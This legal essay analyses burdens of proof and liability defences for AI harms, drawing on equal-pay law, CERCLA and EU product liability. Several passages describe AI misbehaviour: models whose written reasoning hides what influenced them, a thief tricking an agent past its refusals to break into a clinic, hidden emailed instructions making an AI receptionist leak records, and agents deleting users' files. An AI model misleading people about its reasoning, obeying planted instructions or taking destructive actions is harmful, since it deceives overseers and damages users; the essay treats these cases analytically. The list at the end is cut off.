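Suppose the bank that charges a woman 9% and a similar man 7% has to prove what actually explains the difference. If its lending model is a language model, the bank could ask it for a reason. The model would probably give a sensible one, such as two late payments, but that reason might have little to do with how it arrived at 9%.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants whose details suggested different races and sexes. When the instructions included realistic information about the company and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An employer that used this reasoning as its defence in court would have the same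 problem as Maryland, because the reasoning could explain the decision but was not the actual reason for it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem with a simpler test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may mention such hints more often. Still, a court should ask how often a model leaves out what influenced it before accepting the model's account of its reasoning as proof.

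The bank has a better source of evidence because it can rerun the model. It could submit the woman's application without the late payments and change nothing else. If the quote fell from 9% to 7%, the late payments would explain the gap. If it fell only to 8.5%, they would explain a quarter of the gap, and the bank would have to find a lawful reason for the rest. In this respect, a bank with a model may be better able to meet the Act's test than an employer with human managers.

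This works only if the bank still has the exact version of the model and the details the model received. A vendor that updates its model every month may have retired the old version long before a borrower sues. The test also doesn't show whether the factor it identifies is permissible. If removing a career break from the woman's application lowered her rate, the bank would know the reason but might not want to rely on it.

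Rerunning an agent is less informative because what it does depends on the files and messages it finds, and partly on chance. If a developer recreated a customer's computer and ran the agent 100 times, it might delete her folder in four of the runs. A court would learn that the deletion was rare, but not why it happened.

The law could avoid this problem with defences that do not depend on why the agent acted. A developer can prove that the customer approved a deletion, or that someone else altered the agent, without knowing what happened inside the model. Corning had to prove its purpose because three of the Act's defences refer to systems for setting pay and the fourth refers to what the pay difference is based on, but an AI statute need not use the same kind of test.

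If the defence does depend on the reason, and nobody can discover it, the company loses. Sotomayor's argument that the defendant has the facts would not justify that result, since the defendant does not have them either. The burden of proof would then only decide who bears the loss. A legislature might still place the loss on the company because it chose to use a system it could not explain and the customer had no say. That argument is reasonable when the company is a lender that could have used a simpler model, but weaker when it is a hospital and the only model that reliably finds a certain tumour is one nobody can interpret.

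### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The European Union has chosen a less drastic response to missing evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

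Under the directive, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a million lines of log files.

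Rebuttable presumptions also help the claimant. A court must accept them unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

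A further presumption seems almost designed for AI. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court then presumes it. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant in a case about an AI system need not explain the system's characteristics or how they make the proof harder, which she would be unable to do.

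The directive covers people but not companies, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It also leaves out discrimination and purely financial loss, so the woman with the 9% loan would need another law. The manufacturer keeps some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have filled some of those gaps by changing how national courts handled negligence claims. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved the company's fault and showed that the system's output caused her damage, the court would also have presumed that the fault led to the output, as long as this was reasonably likely.

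That would have helped claimants, since tracing a bad output back to a particular mistake in training may be impossible. But they would still have had to prove the mistake, except where the defendant refused disclosure. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### One lost folder under three rules

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to install a program on her laptop, and the next morning a folder of family photographs has disappeared. She did not agree to the deletion. The agent had access to the folder, but so did a backup program. The developer's servers keep a log of every command the agent runs for thirty days.

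If the law gave her only a right to disclosure, she could obtain the log. If it showed that the agent had issued the delete command, she would have proved the cause. Under an ordinary negligence rule, she would still need to show what a careful developer would have done differently, probably with an expert who charges more than the photographs are worth to anyone else. If the backup program was to blame, she would probably learn that from the log before spending much on the case. But if she asked for the log on the fortieth day, it would no longer exist.

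Under the Product Liability Directive, the same log would help her much more. Deleting photographs while installing an unrelated program looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect, and the developer would have to disprove it. If the developer had the log but refused to produce it, the court would again presume a defect, and might well presume that the defect had caused the loss. Her case would be harder if the log had expired on day thirty. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has, so the developer may not have broken any order. She would have to persuade the court that technical complexity had made proof excessively difficult and that a faulty agent was the likely cause. She could fail, because the backup program is an equally plausible cause.

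Under a rule modelled on the Equal Pay Act, she would not have to prove any defect. If the log showed that the agent deleted the photographs, she would win unless the developer proved a listed defence. Without the log, however, this rule might help her less than the European one, because it shifts the burden of proof only for the defences. She would still have to prove, as part of her prima facie case, that the agent deleted the folder.

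A legislature could go further and make the developer prove that its agent was not responsible. She would then win on the fortieth day, but so would a customer whose backup program had deleted the folder. Among millions of users, many will lose files for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a developer without logs could not tell their claims from hers.

American wage law has a more careful solution. In Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co. (1946), the Supreme Court held that workers who could not prove their exact hours because their employer had not kept proper records could rely on a reasonable estimate. The employer then had to produce precise figures or evidence against the estimate. An AI statute could similarly require developers to keep logs for, say, a year, and presume that the agent deleted the photographs if the developer had not kept the logs. She would still have to show that the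 agent had access to the folder and was running when the folder disappeared. A developer that had kept its logs could produce them in response.

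## The three specific defences and their AI counterparts

A developer's logs are useful in court only if they help prove a defence that the law accepts. The Equal Pay Act's three specific defences cover pay that depends on seniority, merit or production. These defences would not help a company whose AI agent has deleted a customer's files, but the way courts apply them suggests what a list of defences for AI harms should contain.

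### How employers prove a pay system

An employer that relies on seniority has to prove that it had a rule linking pay to length of service and that it followed the rule. A Georgia sheriff's department failed to do so in *Irby v. Bittick* (Eleventh Circuit, 1995). Barbara Irby, the only woman among its six investigators, earned much less than two men who had moved over from the city's payroll. The sheriff argued that pay generally depended on the year of hire, but the two men, who had worked in the department since 1983, earned more than deputies hired in 1979 and 1981. The court concluded that there was no seniority system. The sheriff still won under the catch-all defence, because the men had about five more years' experience in the investigations division than Irby.

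City College of San Francisco won with the seniority defence in 2021, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026). A male administrator had complained that a woman in the same role earned more. The college proved that she had already worked there for three years when she took the role, which gave her seniority under its system.

Courts differ on whether the rule must be in writing. The Eleventh Circuit thought it should be. In the Fourth Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Whitin Machine Works Inc* (1980), even the government accepted that an unwritten system could qualify. By January 1977, the company was paying a man $929 a month and two women in the same job $690. It claimed to have an informal seniority system, but the employees testified that they had never heard of one, and the salary histories showed no sign of one. The company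 lost, although the court ordered the trial judge to recalculate the back pay to reflect the man's longer service.

Merit is harder to prove than seniority because somebody has to judge the work. In 1995, Danuta Ryduchowski, an engineer, received a 3.6% raise, while a male colleague doing equal work received 4.4%. In *Ryduchowski v. the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (2000), her employer relied on its annual evaluations to defend the difference. The Second Circuit adopted a test from other appeal courts, under which a merit system must evaluate employees systematically, by criteria fixed in advance, and employees must know about the system.

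The Port Authority's written policy told managers to consider attendance and each person's place in the salary range, but the evaluation form covered neither. A manager described a chart that matched ratings to raises, but the Port Authority never produced it at trial. He said Ryduchowski's rating should have earned her a raise of between 3% and 3.5%. She received slightly more. The court held that the jury could count this against the employer because it suggested that managers were not following their own rules. There was also evidence that one supervisor resented women in the workplace. The court restored the jury's verdict for Ryduchowski.

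The Automobile Club of Missouri did better in 2023 against a software developer who said the club paid men more. Seyfarth Shaw reports that a tool calculated raises from performance ratings, supervisors had little room to adjust them, and senior managers had to approve every recommendation.

The production defence depends on the rate of pay rather than the total. In the Sixth Circuit's *Bence v. Detroit Health Corporation* (1983), a health spa chain paid male managers 7.5% commission on the memberships they sold to men, and female managers 5% on those they sold to women. Sales to women were 50% higher, so, for example, a man who sold $200,000 of memberships and a woman who sold $300,000 would each earn $15,000. The chain argued that this was equal pay, but the court held that pay by quantity means the same rate for each unit sold, and the women had to sell more to earn the same. Wyndham,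 a timeshare company, won a similar case in 2022 because it used one commission schedule for all its sales staff, according to Seyfarth Shaw.

These rules carry over most easily to AI decisions about people. If a bank publishes a scale that adds one percentage point of interest for each late payment, it can use the scale and two repayment records to prove why a woman pays 9% and a man 7%. A bank whose model sets the same rates without a scale is in a weaker position. The model may treat every applicant consistently, but consistency was not enough for the spa chain. The bank would still have to prove which criteria the model used, and it could hardly claim to have told borrowers about criteria it did not know itself.

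### Four tests for a listed defence

The pay cases suggest four tests for any defence in an AI statute. The defence should identify a particular cause of the harm, a court should be able to verify it from records, the claimant should have a realistic chance of refuting it, and proof that the defendant was careful should not be enough to establish it.

When an employer names a specific cause, the claimant knows what to dispute. If the laboratory says that the male technician has six more years of service, the woman knows which dates to check, but she would not know what to check if it cited only sound business reasons. Irby argued that "experience" was too subjective for her to refute. The Eleventh Circuit replied that time in a job is measurable, and that she could have won the point by showing that she had spent as long in similar work.

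Records matter because a company can easily think of a reason after someone sues. JD Supra's *Recent Pay Equity Decision Includes Good Reminders for All Employers* describes a case in which a court rejected Stericycle's explanation for two men's higher pay because the company could not document it. For AI, the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require frontier developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw a conclusion against it.

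The test about care rules out defences such as the laboratory's salary audit, which does not explain why the woman earns less.

### The closed list in CERCLA

Congress used another closed list of defences in the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) of 1980, which makes the owners of contaminated sites, and companies that sent or carried hazardous waste to them, pay for the clean-up. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, they can escape liability only by proving that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war, the conduct of a third party, or some combination of these.

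Companies have tried to add defences to the statute's list. In a case about waste from making wartime fuel, oil companies raised 31 defences, and the court recognised only those in the statute (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). In *United States v. Stringfellow* (Central District of California, 1987), companies connected with a toxic waste site blamed heavy rain and negligence by the state of California. The judge ruled that the rain was foreseeable, that proper drainage channels could have prevented the harm, and that the leaks had several causes. He also struck out due care and the claimant's own fault as defences to liability, though he thought they might affect the damages.

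Under CERCLA, a defendant can use the third-party defence only if the third party was not its employee or agent and did not act in connection with a contract with the defendant. The defendant must also have handled the hazardous substance with due care and taken precautions against the third party's foreseeable actions.

A landlord met these conditions in the Second Circuit's *New York v. Lashins Arcade Co* (1996). A dry cleaner had dumped solvent waste behind a shopping arcade until 1971, and Lashins bought the arcade in 1987. New York argued that Lashins' contract with the seller ruled out the defence. The court held that a contract does so only if it relates to the hazardous substance or gives the defendant some control over the third party, and this was an ordinary sale. Lashins could not have prevented dumping that had ended more than fifteen years before it bought the arcade. Since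 then it had maintained a water filter, tested the water and forbidden its tenants to discharge hazardous substances. New York also argued that Lashins should have helped to pay for the official investigation. The court replied that a defence would be of little use if a defendant had to pay the clean-up costs to qualify for it.

Care therefore counts under CERCLA only when somebody else caused the contamination. If the solvent had leaked from Lashins' own storeroom, its filter and water tests would not have excused it. An AI statute could likewise make care a condition of a defence that applies only when the harm had an outside cause.

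Requiring a sole cause is harsh, but the Equal Pay Act is similarly strict. The employer in the spa case had to prove that sex played no part in the difference in pay. Several companies have often contributed when an AI system does harm, and most of them would have no defence under a sole-cause rule. That is tolerable if a company that pays the victim can recover the others' shares of the damages from them.

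### Extraordinary natural events

If an earthquake throws a warehouse robot off its track and it injures a worker, the company that runs the robot can name the cause and prove it from seismic records. The worker can refute the defence by showing that the robot had been veering for weeks. This defence mainly suits deployers that operate machines. A developer would seldom need it, except perhaps when a flood at its data centre cut off a system controlling equipment.

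According to *Defenses and Exceptions to Liability*, a guide to American environmental law, defendants have had little success with the act-of-God defence under CERCLA. It would probably excuse few AI companies. Companies would be likely to abuse it by stretching "extraordinary event" to cover a power cut, a surge in traffic or an instruction the model had never been given before. A statute should limit the defence to natural events that are not predictable from local conditions. For example, a robot used in a part of California where earthquakes are common should be able to stop safely during one.

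### Deliberate misuse by someone else

Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to break into a dental clinic's computers and copy its patients' records. The developer has trained the agent to refuse such requests, but the thief gets round this by pretending the clinic has hired him to test its security. The developer can name the cause and prove it from the thief's conversation with the agent, so its defence passes the four tests. But the defence would probably fail CERCLA's conditions, because the thief agreed to terms of service that govern how he may use the agent and let the developer close his account. That contract relates to the danger and gives the developer some control over him, and his trick was foreseeable.

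Whether the developer should pay is less clear. The thief chose to commit the crime, and the developer may have spent heavily on preventing it. A developer that had to pay for every such crime might stop serving genuine security testers. But the developer trained the agent to refuse because people would try this, and the clinic had no say in how well that training worked. The thief also probably cannot compensate anyone.

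The clinic has the better case when the agent itself carried out the break-in. The developer sells a system that can commit burglary on request, and its safeguards are part of the product, so their failure is not an outside cause. The developer could still sue the thief for what it had to pay. The Future of Life Institute's product bill is more lenient towards developers, because a court would consider whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to get round them.

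If a legislature denied the defence only for misuse that the developer's safeguards were meant to prevent, a developer with no safeguards would always have the defence. The law should instead name the kinds of misuse that every developer must guard against, such as breaking into computers.

Developers could still use the defence when the harm was caused by people they had no control over. If burglars stole a model's weights from a well-protected data centre and ran the model on their own machines, the developer would be in much the same position as Lashins. A developer that published the weights for anyone to download would not, because it could foresee that some people would misuse them.

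The defence suits deployers better. If the clinic uses an AI receptionist, an outsider could email it hidden instructions that make it forward patients' records. The clinic did not train the model and cannot make it resist such instructions, and its patients could claim from the developer instead. But a clinic could abuse the defence by giving the receptionist access to every record when it needed only the appointment book. CERCLA's requirement of precautions against foreseeable acts would deny it the defence in that case.

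### Substantial modification

A developer that blames someone else's modification can test its claim by running the original and modified models on the same task. Suppose the modified agent deletes a customer's folder in 60 of 100 trials and the original in 4. The modification accounts for most of those deletions, so it probably caused the one in dispute. If both versions still exist, the customer's expert can repeat the trials, which makes this defence unusually easy to check and refute.

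Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, whoever made the alteration replaces the developer as manufacturer, so the victim still has a company to sue. The bill does not count new instructions to the model, a connection to a store of documents, or any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible as alterations. The last exclusion matters most for models with published weights. If outsiders can easily remove a model's safety training, a developer that releases the weights should expect them to do it.

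Developers could abuse the defence by arranging for a small affiliate with no money to make the risky changes. Colorado's law on automated decisions guards against this by requiring that the company making the changes be unaffiliated with the developer. Developers could also describe ordinary customisation by a deployer as a substantial change, so a statute should list the changes that do not qualify, as the institute's bill does.

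Deployers need a version of this defence too. If a developer updates its model overnight and a bookkeeping firm's agent starts deleting records the next morning, the firm can use the version history to prove that the model had changed since the firm tested it. The defence should cover only harm that occurs before the firm has had a reasonable chance to notice the change.

### Compliance with a mandatory rule

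The law sometimes requires an act that harms the claimant. If sanctions law requires a bank to freeze a customer's account, and the bank's AI system does so, the bank has no lawful alternative. This defence attributes the harm to a legal requirement, and the customer can refute it by proving that the sanctions list refers to a different person with the same name. Both developers and deployers could use this defence.

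Safety rules are different, because they usually require precautions. A developer that has run every mandatory test before releasing an agent has evidence of care, but the tests do not explain why the agent deleted a folder. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, compliance with regulations or industry practice does not by itself defeat a claim. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead give partial immunity to developers that publish safety documents. Companies could abuse a general compliance defence by lobbying for weak rules and then relying on them.

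CERCLA takes a middle course by exempting companies from paying for releases that a federal permit allows, while still letting victims sue under other laws. Its exception for damage to natural resources is narrower. The defendant must prove that an official environmental assessment specifically identified the damage as irreversible, that the permit authorised it, and that the site operated within the permit's terms.

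An AI regulator could similarly approve a fraud filter knowing that it would wrongly block one card payment in 1,000. A customer whose payment was blocked would then have no strict liability claim while the filter stayed within that rate. The approval would have to name the harm and the rate, or companies would ask for permits that covered almost anything.

### The claimant's own fault

The claimants in *Stringfellow* were governments protecting public health, and the judge would not let their fault defeat liability. Congress treated private claimants differently in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act's list of general defences, reproduced by OpenJurist, is nearly the same as CERCLA's, but a separate provision says a company is not liable to a claimant to the extent that the claimant's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the spill.

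An AI statute could distinguish a customer's deliberate conduct from her carelessness. If she hides an instruction in her own files so that an agent will delete them and she can claim compensation, she should receive nothing. If she ignores a clear warning and gives an agent her administrator password, and it wipes a shared drive she never asked it to touch, her carelessness should only reduce her compensation, because the agent still did something it should not have done.

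Both developers and deployers would be tempted to overuse this defence. If an agent asks for confirmation 200 times a day, people learn to click "yes" without reading, but the developer still has 200 recorded approvals. A court should count an approval only if the request described the particular action. Companies could also use small print to avoid liability, which the Future of Life Institute's bill addresses by voiding terms that waive or limit a user's claims. The defence should hardly ever apply against outsiders. OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face's systems, but a company does not give permission to enter its systems by having imperfect security.

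### Which defences to list

| Defence | Who could use it | Verdict | Reason | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary natural event | Mainly deployers that run machines | List it | Outside records can confirm the event | Treating power cuts or unfamiliar inputs as disasters |
| Misuse by someone outside the defendant's control | Deployers; developers in rare cases, such as stolen weights | List it, with CERCLA's conditions | It names another person as the cause | Giving an agent needless access and blaming the attacker |
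| Misuse that every developer must guard against | Developers | Do not list it | The failed safeguard is part of the product | Safeguards that exist only on paper |
| Substantial modification by someone else | Developers; deployers after an unannounced update | List it | Both sides can compare the two versions | Using a penniless affiliate to make risky changes |
| An act that the law required | Both | List it | The defendant had no lawful alternative | Reading a vague rule as a command |
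| Compliance with safety rules | Both | Do not list it, except for harms a regulator has specifically approved | It proves only care | Lobbying for weak rules |
| Harm the claimant caused deliberately | Both | List it | The claimant chose the outcome | Accusing honest users of fraud |
| The claimant's carelessness | Both | Use it only to reduce compensation | The system still did something wrongful | Small print and constant requests for approval |

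## The catch-all defence and the risk of an open list

No legislature can foresee every innocent explanation for a harm, so the Equal Pay Act of 1963 adds to its three specific defences a fourth, for a pay gap based on "any other factor other than sex". American judges disagree about whether this clause covers almost any reason or only reasons connected with the work. A similar clause in an AI statute would cause the same disagreement, which would be harder to settle because most AI harms have no single forbidden reason comparable to sex.

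### Why Congress left the list open

The House committee that approved the bill included a broad exception because it was "impossible to list each and every exception", according to the report quoted in the Second Circuit's *Eisenhauer v. Culinary Institute of America* (2023). The committee's examples included extra pay for night shifts, heavy lifting, experience and training. It also mentioned "red circle" rates, which an employer pays when it temporarily moves workers to easier jobs but keeps them on their old wage so that they will be available when needed again. Charles Goodell, a sponsor of the bill, told the House that sex was the only factor the bill restricted.

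The bill's supporters did not accept every neutral-sounding rule. Representative Edith Green opposed a proposal to allow higher wages for heads of household with more dependants, because the bill was about merit and the work performed. In 1963 most heads of household were men, so the rule could have preserved much of the pay gap without mentioning sex.

### Must the factor relate to the job?

Jenny Wernsing, an investigator for the Illinois Department of Human Services, started in 1998 at $2,478 a month. Charles Bingaman, whom the department hired at about the same time for the same work, started at $3,739. The department gave recruits at least their previous salary, plus a raise if its pay scale allowed one. Bingaman had been earning $3,399 and Wernsing $1,925.

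The Seventh Circuit ruled for the department in 2005. In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Wernsing v. Department of Human Services*, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the Act requires only that an employer have a reason other than sex, even if it is not a good one. He accepted that previous salaries would be no defence if the earlier employers had discriminated, but Wernsing had offered no evidence of that.

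The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result on similar facts. Fresno County's education office took each recruit's previous pay, added 5% and chose the nearest step on its salary schedule. It hired Aileen Rizo, a maths consultant, in 2009 at $62,133. In 2012 she learned that a new male consultant had started at $79,088. In *Aileen Rizo v. Jim Yovino*, Judge Christen (2020) held that only job-related factors qualify for the catch-all defence. The three specific defences all concern work, and Christen reasoned that Congress would have had no need to list them if any reason other than sex were enough. Previous pay did not qualify because it came from a different job.

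In Eisenhauer, the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning. Anita Eisenhauer, a professor at a culinary school, earned $111,263 in 2019, while a male colleague with a similar course load earned $118,080. He had started on a higher salary, and a union contract had since given everyone the same percentage raises. She did not claim that the difference in starting salaries was discriminatory, but argued that the gap no longer reflected any difference between their jobs. The majority replied that seniority need not relate to a particular job either, since an employee can build it up in other roles at the same company. In its view, Congress listed three common reasons for unequal pay and then allowed any other reason except sex.

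The majority also pointed out that Congress used the words "job related" in Title VII but not in the Equal Pay Act. That comparison proves little, because Congress added those words to Title VII in 1991. The plain wording of the clause and Goodell's statement are more persuasive evidence. The best evidence for the Ninth Circuit's reading is the committee's list of examples, nearly all of which concern the job.

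Chief Judge Debra Livingston agreed that Eisenhauer should lose her federal claim but would have required a legitimate business reason. That test would cover red circle rates, which serve the employer's interests without reflecting the worker's current job. It would also let judges decide which business reasons are legitimate, a power Easterbrook thought Congress had not given them. The Supreme Court has yet to choose among the competing tests. The law review article *Textualism Canons Applied to Equal Pay Act* (2026) examines which of them could survive the Court's usual methods of reading statutes.

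### Previous pay as a stand-in for sex

The Federal Circuit's *Boyer v. United States* (2024) takes a position between Wernsing and Rizo. Leslie Boyer, a pharmacist at a veterans' hospital in Alabama, started at $115,364, close to her previous salary. A man hired six months later started at $126,223, after earning $130,000 elsewhere. The court held that previous pay looks neutral but is often a proxy for sex. An employer may rely on previous pay only if it proves that the earlier salaries were not based on sex, or if it also relied on another permitted factor, such as experience. While the appeal was pending, the government banned federal agencies from using salary history to set new employees' pay.

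Christen had already objected to letting employers rely on previous pay in combination with other factors. If a man's greater experience explains the whole gap, the employer can rely on experience alone. If it explains only part of the gap, the rest may still come from past discrimination. The Federal Circuit answered that a difference in experience probably explains the earlier pay gap too. That may often be true, but a court would need evidence that it was true of the two employees in the case.

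Four Federal Circuit judges dissented when the court declined to rehear *Boyer v. United States* (Moore, Lourie and colleagues, 2024). *Addressing Perpetual Pay Inequity* (2025) criticises the decision from the other side, for making the Act's strict liability standard less clear.

The distinction between a proxy and a genuine reason would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a bank's lending model charges more to people who have taken career breaks, and most of them are women. Under Wernsing, the bank could name the career break as a factor other than sex. Under Boyer's reasoning, it would also have to prove that the break was not a stand-in for sex, which it could do by comparing women with women and men with men. If people with career breaks miss more payments within each group, the break helps predict repayment. If the difference disappears within each group, the model was using the break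 as a proxy for sex.

### Appeal rulings in 2025 and 2026

The Seventh Circuit still accepts previous pay as a reason for unequal pay, but it now examines employers' explanations closely. In *Cheryl Lane v. Stericycle, Inc*, Judge Pryor (2025) considered the pay of four women and nine men whom a waste-disposal company had moved into the same senior sales role. Seven of the men had transferred on their existing salaries, and the court accepted this as the reason they earned more. The company said the other two men and the women had all received raises because they were promoted. But the women might have received theirs only after they complained. Even if the women's raises did come with promotion, that would not explain why their pay rose to $98,000 while one of the two men's rose to $110,990. The court sent that part of the case back for trial.

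An employer in the Seventh Circuit can therefore rely on almost any reason that explains the actual amount of the pay difference. This test would be hard to meet for a bank whose model uses hundreds of details about each borrower. The bank would have to show how much of a two-point difference in interest each detail caused, although it would not have to show that any of them was a good reason for charging more.

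JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Pay Differential in Equal Pay Act Case* reports that in April 2025 the court accepted budget limits and market forces as a defence in a case brought by a school psychologist. Seyfarth Shaw describes the argument that an employer desperately needed a psychologist in 2019 but not in 2021. Corning Glass also blamed the labour market, but it paid men more because men refused to work for women's wages. A shortage in a particular year would also have raised the salary of a woman hired that year.

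A pay gap is easier to defend when it comes from a fixed formula than when it comes from the employer's discretion. The culinary school won partly because its union contract did not let it vary the annual raises. Morgan State University argued that Leah Hollis's pay gap also came from lawful differences in starting salaries. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025) reports that the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025 because the university could choose whether to raise her salary later.

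Timothy Moore, who had persuaded the Federal Circuit that he did not have to prove discrimination, eventually lost under the catch-all defence. The Court of Federal Claims (2025) held that he earned less because he had not applied to the agency's pay programme. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit ruled in March 2026 that the government had also proved a factor other than sex in the case of Debra Blackwell, the border agency manager.

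### How strict is the Act?

Suppose the laboratory pays a $6,000 supplement to technicians who have never taken a career break. The woman has taken one and the man has not. The rule disadvantages women because more women than men take breaks, though nobody intended this. Under a disparate impact law, the laboratory would have to justify the supplement. Whether it must do so under the Equal Pay Act depends on the catch-all defence.

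Two Supreme Court cases suggest that it need not. In County of Washington v. Gunther (1981), female jail guards in Oregon, who did different work from the male guards, alleged that the county paid them about 70% as much as the men even though its own survey had valued their jobs at about 95% of the men's. The Court let them sue under Title VII without identifying a man who did equal work, but held that the Act's four defences also apply to such claims. It said that Title VII is generally concerned with practices that are "fair in form", whereas Congress had designed the fourth defence to confine the Act to pay gaps attributable to sex discrimination.

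In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), police officers in Mississippi challenged the city's decision to give proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. The Court held that the age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims, but the officers lost because the city's aim of matching pay in nearby forces was reasonable. Four justices contrasted the age statute, which excuses only "reasonable" factors, with the Equal Pay Act, which excuses any factor other than sex, "reasonable or unreasonable". They cited the Equal Pay Act as an example of how Congress could rule out disparate impact claims if it wanted to.

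Neither case decided whether a woman with an equal-pay claim can challenge a neutral pay rule, so these passages are not binding on that question. Easterbrook's opinion in Wernsing still cites Gunther for the view that the Act has no disparate impact component, and it calls sex discrimination "an intentional wrong". The Ninth Circuit requires a job-related reason, which makes the Act work more like a disparate impact law. Even the Second Circuit's broad reading excludes factors that unintentionally mask sex-based pay.

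"Strict liability" therefore describes the employee's case accurately but overstates what the Act does overall. She never has to prove intent or carelessness, and an employer that cannot explain the gap must pay even if it acted innocently. But if the employer proves that the career-break supplement explains the gap, it probably wins in the Seventh Circuit and might lose in the Ninth. The most exact label would be strict liability for unexplained pay gaps and, in the Ninth Circuit, also for gaps whose explanation is unrelated to the job.

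That label makes the Act a better model for opaque AI decisions than for harmful but well-understood ones. A bank that cannot explain why its model charged a woman 9% interest would lose however courts read the catch-all. If the bank could trace the rate to her career break, it might win under a broad reading, even though pricing on career breaks puts women at a disadvantage.

### Narrowing or closing the list

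The Paycheck Fairness Act, a federal bill introduced repeatedly since the 1990s, would narrow the catch-all defence. An employer would have to prove a "bona fide factor other than sex, such as education, training, or experience". The factor would have to be job-related, consistent with business necessity and not based on an earlier sex-based difference in pay. Recent versions also require it to explain the whole pay gap. The employer would still lose if the employee proved that another practice would serve the same purpose without the gap and that the employer had refused to adopt that practice. The House last passed the bill in 2021, but the Senate never has.

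Some states have already made similar changes. New York has required a job-related factor since 2016. As a result, the Second Circuit upheld the culinary school's victory on Eisenhauer's federal claim but revived her state claim over the same salaries.

Massachusetts removed the catch-all. Since July 2018 its law has allowed pay differences only for seniority, merit, production or sales, geographic location, necessary travel, and education, training or experience reasonably related to the job. Colorado enacted a similar closed list in 2019, which took effect in 2021. These lists cover most of the reasons employers offered in the federal cases, but not previous pay or a shortage of candidates in a particular year.

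Britain kept an open list and varied what the employer must prove. Under section 69 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer must show that a "material factor" explains the gap and does not involve treating the woman less favourably because of her sex. The House of Lords held under an earlier statute that such a factor needs no further justification. But if the woman shows that the factor puts women doing equal work at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also prove that the factor is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

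The laboratory's career-break supplement would produce different results under these rules.

| Rule | What the laboratory would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit | The supplement actually explains the $6,000 |
| Second Circuit | The same, and that the supplement does not mask sex-based pay |
| Ninth Circuit | Uninterrupted service is related to the job |
| Paycheck Fairness Act | The supplement is job-related and necessary to the business |
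| Massachusetts | The supplement rewards seniority or relevant experience; otherwise it has no defence |
| Britain | The supplement is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, if it puts women at a particular disadvantage |

The British approach suits AI decisions about people best. A model may use hundreds of details, and a legislature could not sensibly list the acceptable ones in advance. The legislature could instead let the bank rely on any detail that had no unequal effect and require a justification for those that did. Borrowers would need the bank's data to prove an unequal effect, but the bank could calculate it easily.

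### Pay gaps that arise by chance

Closing the list makes employers liable for differences that have no systematic cause. Suppose three men and three women do equal work and their six salaries all differ for reasons unrelated to sex. The three highest earners could be any of 20 groups of three, and only one of those groups is all women. So the probability that at least one woman earns less than one of the men, and could bring a claim, is 19 in 20. The probability that at least one man could bring a claim is the same.

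The objection economists raise in Law360 to the one-comparator rule becomes stronger if the law also closes the list of defences. The federal catch-all at least allows an employer to try to prove that a man earned more because he bargained harder or applied during a busy month. If the list were closed, those explanations would fail even if they were true and had nothing to do with sex.

The best reply is that employers choose salaries and can change them. A company that doesn't want to be liable for random gaps can use a pay scale. If a gap appears anyway, the company can raise the lower salary before anyone sues. Ignoring very small gaps would remove the least deserving claims.

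Many AI models choose among possible answers partly at random. If a bank ran the same loan application twice, its model might quote 7% and then 7.5%. Under the Second Circuit's reading, the bank could argue that the random choice was a factor other than sex, and prove it by running the application many times. A closed list of defences would make the bank liable. That seems right, because the bank could easily average several quotes or use a fixed scale, and the borrower gains nothing from the randomness.

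For physical harm or lost data, chance is an even weaker excuse. If an agent deletes a customer's folder in 4 of 100 identical runs, the developer can explain that the customer was unlucky, but it still released an agent with that failure rate.

### How a due-care defence changes the rule

If a law against AI agents deleting files ended its list of defences with "any other reasonable cause", a judge would have to decide what was reasonable. The judge would probably start by asking how careful the developer had been.

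Suppose a statute makes developers strictly liable whenever an agent deletes a customer's files without permission, but excuses any developer that proves it took reasonable care. This turns strict liability into negligence in four steps:

1. The customer proves that the agent deleted her files without permission.
2. A developer that proves it took reasonable care pays nothing.
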